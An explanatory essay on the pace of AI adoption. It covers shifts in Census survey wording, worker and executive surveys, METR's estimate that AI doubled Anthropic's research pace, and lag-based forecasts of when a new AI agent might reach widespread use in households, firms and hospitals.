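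- From November 2025, it was whether the business had used AI "in any of its business functions".
- From 19 October 2026, the wording became "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. An executive order had told federal agencies to use the new term.

Willison (2026) quotes all three in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Before the first change in wording, the share of firms answering yes rose from about 5.7% to 9.6% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve (Allen, 2026). In the first survey with the new wording, the share was 17.3%, so changing a few words raised it by more than the whole previous year had. The share rose by 159% among manufacturers, compared with 47% for professional services. A factory whose accountants used a chatbot could reasonably have answered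 no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Readers who don't know that the survey's wording changed could misjudge the trend in either direction. In September 2025 an investment firm published a chart of the Census figures that seemed to show large companies giving up AI, as the share using it fell from about 14% to 12%. Five months later, under the new wording, the share was about 30%.

The rate has risen steadily since then, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the table of survey results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The switch to "Super Intelligence" made no visible difference. The rate was 24.2% in the first survey after the switch and 25.0% in the second, which ran to 1 November.

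Firms also predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, in surveys from December to May, 20 to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. Six months after those surveys, about 21 to 25% were using it.

A second official survey, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, found far higher adoption than the Census did. The bank asked senior executives about AI in November 2025 and estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, and 54% at firms using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. At about the same time, the Census rate was 18%, and Bick and his co-authors found 41% of workers using generative AI.

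Allen attributes most of these gaps to what each survey counts. Counting workers instead of firms gives a higher rate, because the largest firms use AI most and employ most of the workers. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. About 41% of these firms used AI by October 2026, compared with 23% of firms with one to four employees.

But weighting by employment accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census and Atlanta figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census paper, weights the bureau's own answers this way and gets 32%. The rest of the gap must come mainly from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen suggests that firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say their companies use AI. About a tenth of the businesses in the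 Census survey also answer that they don't know.

The 32% is also lower than the 41% of workers who said they used generative AI for their jobs. If both figures were accurate and covered the same workers, at least 9% of workers would be using it at firms that report no use. Employees do bring in tools without telling anyone, but the worker survey also covers people the Census survey leaves out, such as the self-employed.

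FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records and reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, about twice the Census rate. The data probably come from customers of the payments company Ramp, who are unlikely to be typical of American firms. The Census figure is the best of these estimates of the share of all businesses using AI, but it can be compared over time only when the survey question is worded the same way.

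### How much of the work

A technology can arrive quickly and still be little used, as Comin and Mestieri found for computers in poorer countries. The same people who answer Bick and his co-authors' questions about whether they use AI also estimate how long they spend on it. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the results for American workers:

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
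|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% of workers | 39.2% of workers |
| Work hours assisted by it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved by it | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the share of working time that a weekly user spends with AI, which rose from 14.5% to 16%. The number of weekly users grew by 39% and the time each one spent by about 11%, so most of the increase in hours came from new users. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but Bick and colleagues describe average weekly hours among people who use it at work as flat.

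Reported time savings per hour of AI-assisted work didn't grow either, going from about 23 minutes to 21, even though the models improved a great deal in those two years. People were guessing how long their work would have taken without AI, so a difference of two minutes means little. Later adopters may also have jobs in which AI helps less.

Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those they regularly used AI for. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI for something. But fewer than 3% of tasks have a majority of workers using it. The highest rate is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody in the sample used AI to drive trucks or to collect specimens from patients.

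AI use can be low even in jobs where AI could help. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) gives the example of medical secretaries and administrative assistants. A common measure of how much AI could help with each job predicts that 61% of them would use it, but 16.8% do. They handle sensitive records, and privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes probably hold them back.

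Managers report a similar pattern in their own work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of the firms actively used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. Many uses outside work are also still uncommon. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% of American adults used chatbots for news and 10% for emotional support.

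All these surveys miss uses that people don't notice, such as suggestions built into a word processor, so actual use is somewhat higher.

Measures of AI adoption can differ widely even within one organisation. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. AI completed only about 12% of changes alone. An employer survey would record only that the laboratory uses AI, not how much of the work AI does.

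*One Click Away*, a study by Oreopoulos and Low published in August, tested the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. It found small gains in learning, similar to those the website produces without the tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, so the trial gives little evidence of how well it works for those who do. Counting schools with access would put adoption in the trial at 100% and overstate use, much as counting signal coverage does for 4G.

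Utah is deliberately limiting the use of AI prescribing in a pilot. Since 5 October, software from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, then check a weekly sample. Because supervision decreases with the number of patients treated, getting through the stages could take weeks or might take years, depending on demand. A better model would shorten the first two stages only if it attracted more patients.

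Americans were quick to try generative AI. Half of working-age adults were using it within about two and a half years of its public launch, but the shift from first use to routine use is still under way. Electric motors took 16 years from their first factory installation to reach about 5% of American factory power, and 20 more to reach half. AI was assisting a similar share of work hours within four years of ChatGPT's launch, though shares of work hours and horsepower measure different things. Two years of figures on AI-assisted hours are too few to tell how long AI will take to reach half.

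## What past lags can say about AI capabilities not yet in use

Companies already sell generative AI, so researchers can count its users. But many arguments about AI concern capabilities that nobody has demonstrated, such as a system that could run a company without supervision. Some people expect such systems to take decades to spread, as electricity did. Others reply that software need not spread so slowly, especially software that can write more software.

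### From an idea to a working system

An AI capability goes through the same four stages as any other invention: conception, demonstration, release and spread. Nearly all studies of past inventions measure the lag from demonstration or later. The main exceptions are Gilfillan, who gives 176 years from first thought to working model, and Battelle, which gives 6 to 32 years from conception to first realisation. Both cover only ideas that eventually worked.

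Suppose a share p of all ideas of some kind ever work, and F(t) is the share of those successes that somebody demonstrates within t years. The chance that somebody demonstrates a new idea within t years is then

p × F(t)

A list of successes can at best give F(t), the share of successful ideas that work within t years, but not p, the chance that a new idea ever works. If half of the successful ideas work within 20 years, a new idea has a 45% chance of working within 20 years when p is 0.9, but only a 5% chance when p is 0.1.

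A long wait doesn't prove much either. If an idea has gone t years without a demonstration, the chance that it will ever work is

p(1 − F(t)) / (1 − pF(t))

If p and F(t) are both one half, the result is one third, so 20 years without success reduce the chance from 50% to 33%. In 1964 Gilfillan still listed the voice-operated writing machine as awaited, 72 years after it was proposed, and phones now take dictation. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI hoped that ten people could make major progress in two months. They were badly wrong about the timing, but that didn't mean the machines they had in mind were impossible.

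Past lags can't be used to predict when a capability that nobody has demonstrated will arrive, and they aren't evidence that it is impossible. They can be used to estimate how long it would take to spread if somebody demonstrated it in a given year. The Commission's ten-year rule of 1966 had the same limit, because it can be used to forecast only as far ahead as the lag it relies on. If developers can go from demonstration to release in two months, a survey of today's demonstrations is little help in predicting which products will be on sale in five years. It may still help a good deal in predicting which ones will be in common use.

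### The case for slow deployment

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They treat progress in methods (such as large language models), product development and adoption as separate processes, each with its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives an example from programming. The language model is the method and an AI code editor is the product. Early adoption is people making simple apps for themselves, and the last stage, adaptation, would be extreme personalisation of software.

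Safety is one limit on how quickly AI capabilities come into use. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables, and none used transformers. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to catch in testing. For example, the health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and by then a prediction is too late to be useful.

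The sepsis tool is good evidence that testing has to be slow. The survey of 50 uses is weaker evidence of a lag, because people who use old methods aren't always slow to adopt new ones. An agency that keeps using a simple regression to predict reoffending isn't behind if the regression predicts about as well as a transformer would.

Organisations also limit how quickly AI comes into use. Much of what a firm knows is not written down, so developers have to learn it by trial in each industry and sometimes each firm, and privacy rules restrict sharing. Trials are also slow when mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how much driving each new version could do.

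The essay also cites an estimate that generative AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours in August 2024. The newer estimate, for spring 2026, is 6.3%.

Narayanan later restated the argument with a condition at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

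In November, Lee Vinsel's newsletter similarly described people as adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). That description fits the figures for working hours better than those for first use.

### The case for fast deployment

One argument that AI capabilities will spread quickly is that software needs no new equipment. As soon as a capability is ready, a company can add it to an app that hundreds of millions of people already have. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, because "deployment is not diffusion." People still have to find a use for the capability and change how they work. Early enthusiasm doesn't prove that they will. The social network Threads, which the guide calls "something of a dud", initially grew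 at least as fast as ChatGPT.

Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that chose the model automatically. This example suggests both that users can be slow to change their habits and that a developer can shorten the lag by making the change for them. A developer can do this when a new capability fits into something people already do, but it is much harder when using the capability means handing over a job or changing who is responsible for mistakes.

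The other part of the case is that AI can do the work that used to slow deployment. Connecting a new system to a firm's records, testing it and rewriting procedures around it can take skilled people years. If AI did most of that work, organisations might adopt the next system much sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the tasks AI takes over are seldom the bottlenecks, because earlier software has already sped them up. Regulation and the need for many organisations to change together are harder to overcome. American air traffic controllers, for instance, still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

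Supporters of fast deployment could reply that new firms can start with AI, without waiting for old firms to replace their systems. Old factories that still worked caused much of the delay in the spread of the electric motor, and a software system is easier to replace than a factory. The argument seems plausible for accounting or advertising, but a new airline would still have to use the existing air traffic control system.

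The two sides also disagree about self-improvement. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent, treats it as central. Narayanan and Kapoor think a better technical design can't remove limits outside the system, such as laws and the need to experiment on people. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, suggests that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it isn't evidence about how fast AI will spread.

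### Development speed at Anthropic and Google

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

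The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines results from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

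At 1.9 times the old pace, a capability that would have taken five years to develop takes 2.6. It takes 4.5 years at the low end of the range, 1.1 times the old pace, and 1.7 years at the high end, 2.9 times. These figures assume that the new pace lasts and that the capability is one that benchmarks measure. Benchmarks don't measure many jobs, because those jobs have no clear right answer.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

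By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt reported that Google credited the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, however, by the end of November the laboratory was attributing Gemini's recent advances to recursive self-improvement, and AI agents controlled part of the computing resources used to develop the next models.

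The two statements from Google can both be true. AI can contribute a good deal to progress without making it faster than before, if each advance takes more work than the last. The November statement is less useful for forecasting because it is about what caused the gains and doesn't measure how fast they came.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the doubling understates how much AI is helping. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result:

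- Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the work must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
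- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the current figure may be about 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. She writes that if AI keeps speeding up its own development this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thinks full self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. One year of faster progress at one company is weak evidence for a forecast that depends on so many steps.

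Cotra's model also lends some support to the other side on deployment. On her figures, doing one kind of work ten times as fast only doubles overall progress, because the other inputs don't speed up with it. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, models a similar limit in programming, where faster coding can raise a company's total output of code only up to a point if the other work is a strict bottleneck. Others at METR disagree with his model's assumptions and conclusion.

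For a project that has to finish one task before starting the next, the limit is easy to calculate. If AI can do a share s of the work m times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

Suppose a hospital needs twelve months to introduce a new system. If nine of those months are software work and AI does that work ten times as fast, the project takes 3.9 months. If only three are software work and the other nine are trials and training, it takes 9.3 months. The two sides disagree mostly about which case is more typical.

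Even time savings can overstate how much value AI adds. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI to quickly do extra tasks that were not worth doing before.

### Release dates and computing capacity

The interval between demonstration and release can now be very short. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to make their software more secure. About two months later, on 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The median interval for Enos's 35 products and processes was 8 years.

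The two dates don't measure quite the same interval as Enos's did. Anthropic had Mythos working before announcing it, so the full interval from first demonstration was longer than two months. Fable 5 also came with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so part of what Anthropic had demonstrated in April was still not on general sale. The case shows how fast a company can release a model when it wants to, but it offers little evidence about a capability the company considers too dangerous to sell.

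A shortage of computing capacity could also delay widespread use, since every user needs a share of the chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. In November it estimated that capacity to run AI agents, counting all chips sold so far, had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit the work better. It expects that pace to slow.

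These rates give a rough idea of how long a shortage of computing capacity could limit the use of AI at work. AI assists about 6.3% of American work hours, so assisting half of them would take about eight times as much computing, if each assisted hour needed as much as it does now. If the capacity available for this grew in line with Epoch AI's two estimates, the increase would take 2.3 years at 2.5-fold annual growth and 1.4 years at 4.6-fold growth. If agents working on their own needed ten times as much computing per hour, it would take 4.8 and 2.9 years respectively. A shortage of capacity could therefore delay widespread use by several years, but a delay of decades would require a sharp slowdown in chip production.

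### One capability in three settings

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer demonstrates an AI agent that can read a long set of records, find what is wrong and correct it without supervision. A household might use it for a tax return, a firm for its monthly accounts and a hospital to adjust patients' medicines. The forecast below makes these assumptions:

- The agent eventually succeeds in all three settings.
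- "Widespread use" means that half of its eventual users in the United States have taken it up, however little they use it.
- At the slow end of each range, and at both ends for the hospital, use is at 1% of its eventual level when sales begin and then follows a logistic curve. Reaching half then takes 1.05 times the growth duration.
- Past intervals apply unchanged, with no allowance for AI speeding them up.

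Consumer software takes between two months, as from Mythos to Fable 5, and three years, as from the transformer to the first sale of GPT-3, to be released. It then takes between 2.5 years, as generative AI did after ChatGPT, and 21 years to spread. The 21-year figure is based on the HATCH data that Greene and colleagues used, in which technologies that individuals buy had a median growth duration of 20 years.

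For a firm's internal process, the slow estimate of the time before first use is 5 years, Lynn's average for commercial development after 1945. The fast estimate for the spread among firms comes from the Census Bureau's survey, in which the share of American employers using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in just under eleven months. If the share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it would reach half at about the start of 2029, six years after ChatGPT's release. The slow estimate for the spread is 28 years, based on the median growth duration of 27 years for technologies that firms buy. Mansfield found one innovation that reached half the firms in about a year, but only within a single industry.

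For a regulated or physical use, the low estimate of the time before first sale is 8 years, which is how long American pesticides took to get from discovery to approval in the mid-1970s. The high estimate is 24 years, the median for the electricity technologies that Gross and colleagues studied. Spread then takes another 18 years if the growth duration matches the median for digital technologies in HATCH, or 42 years if it matches the median for customised ones.

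| Setting | Demonstration to first sale or use (years) | From then to half of eventual users (years) | Total (years) | Half reached in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer software | 0.2–3 | 2.5–21 | 3–24 | 2029–2050 |
| A firm's internal process | 0.2–5 | 6–28 | 6–33 | 2033–2060 |
| Regulated or physical use | 8–24 | 18–42 | 26–66 | 2052–2092 |

Each total adds two fast cases or two slow ones, so these ranges are not confidence intervals. The HATCH figures also mostly measure amounts in use rather than numbers of users. The fast end is more believable for consumer software. The household products that Van den Bulte studied had a growth duration of 6.9 years by about 1980, which would make the total roughly 10 years even after a slow release. Most working-age Americans already use some generative AI, so a company could bring a new capability to many of them with an update.

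The range for regulated uses is the least certain because those uses differ so much. Utah's pilot of AI prescribing began less than four years after ChatGPT's release, so limited commercial use can start well before 8 years. A system that controls machinery or adjusts doses of dangerous drugs would probably take longer to win approval than one that prescribes acne cream.

The intervals in the table start in the year an invention is first demonstrated, so for an AI agent that nobody has demonstrated, they have not yet begun. They also don't account for the chance that the agent fails. If it had a 50% chance of succeeding in hospitals, the chance that half of all hospitals ever used it would be at most 50%.

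The table also shows that faster development would shorten the lag most for regulated uses. If AI halved the time before first sale, the total for these uses would fall from 26–66 years to 24–54. This leaves the last 42 months of the pesticide case unchanged, because regulators and long feeding studies largely determined them. For consumer software and firms' internal processes, the top of each range would fall by only about two years and the bottom would hardly change. If AI also halved the time from first sale to half of eventual users, the range for regulated uses would fall to 15–33 years. Reaching widespread use much earlier therefore depends mainly on whether AI can help organisations change faster, which METR's study of research at Anthropic did not measure.
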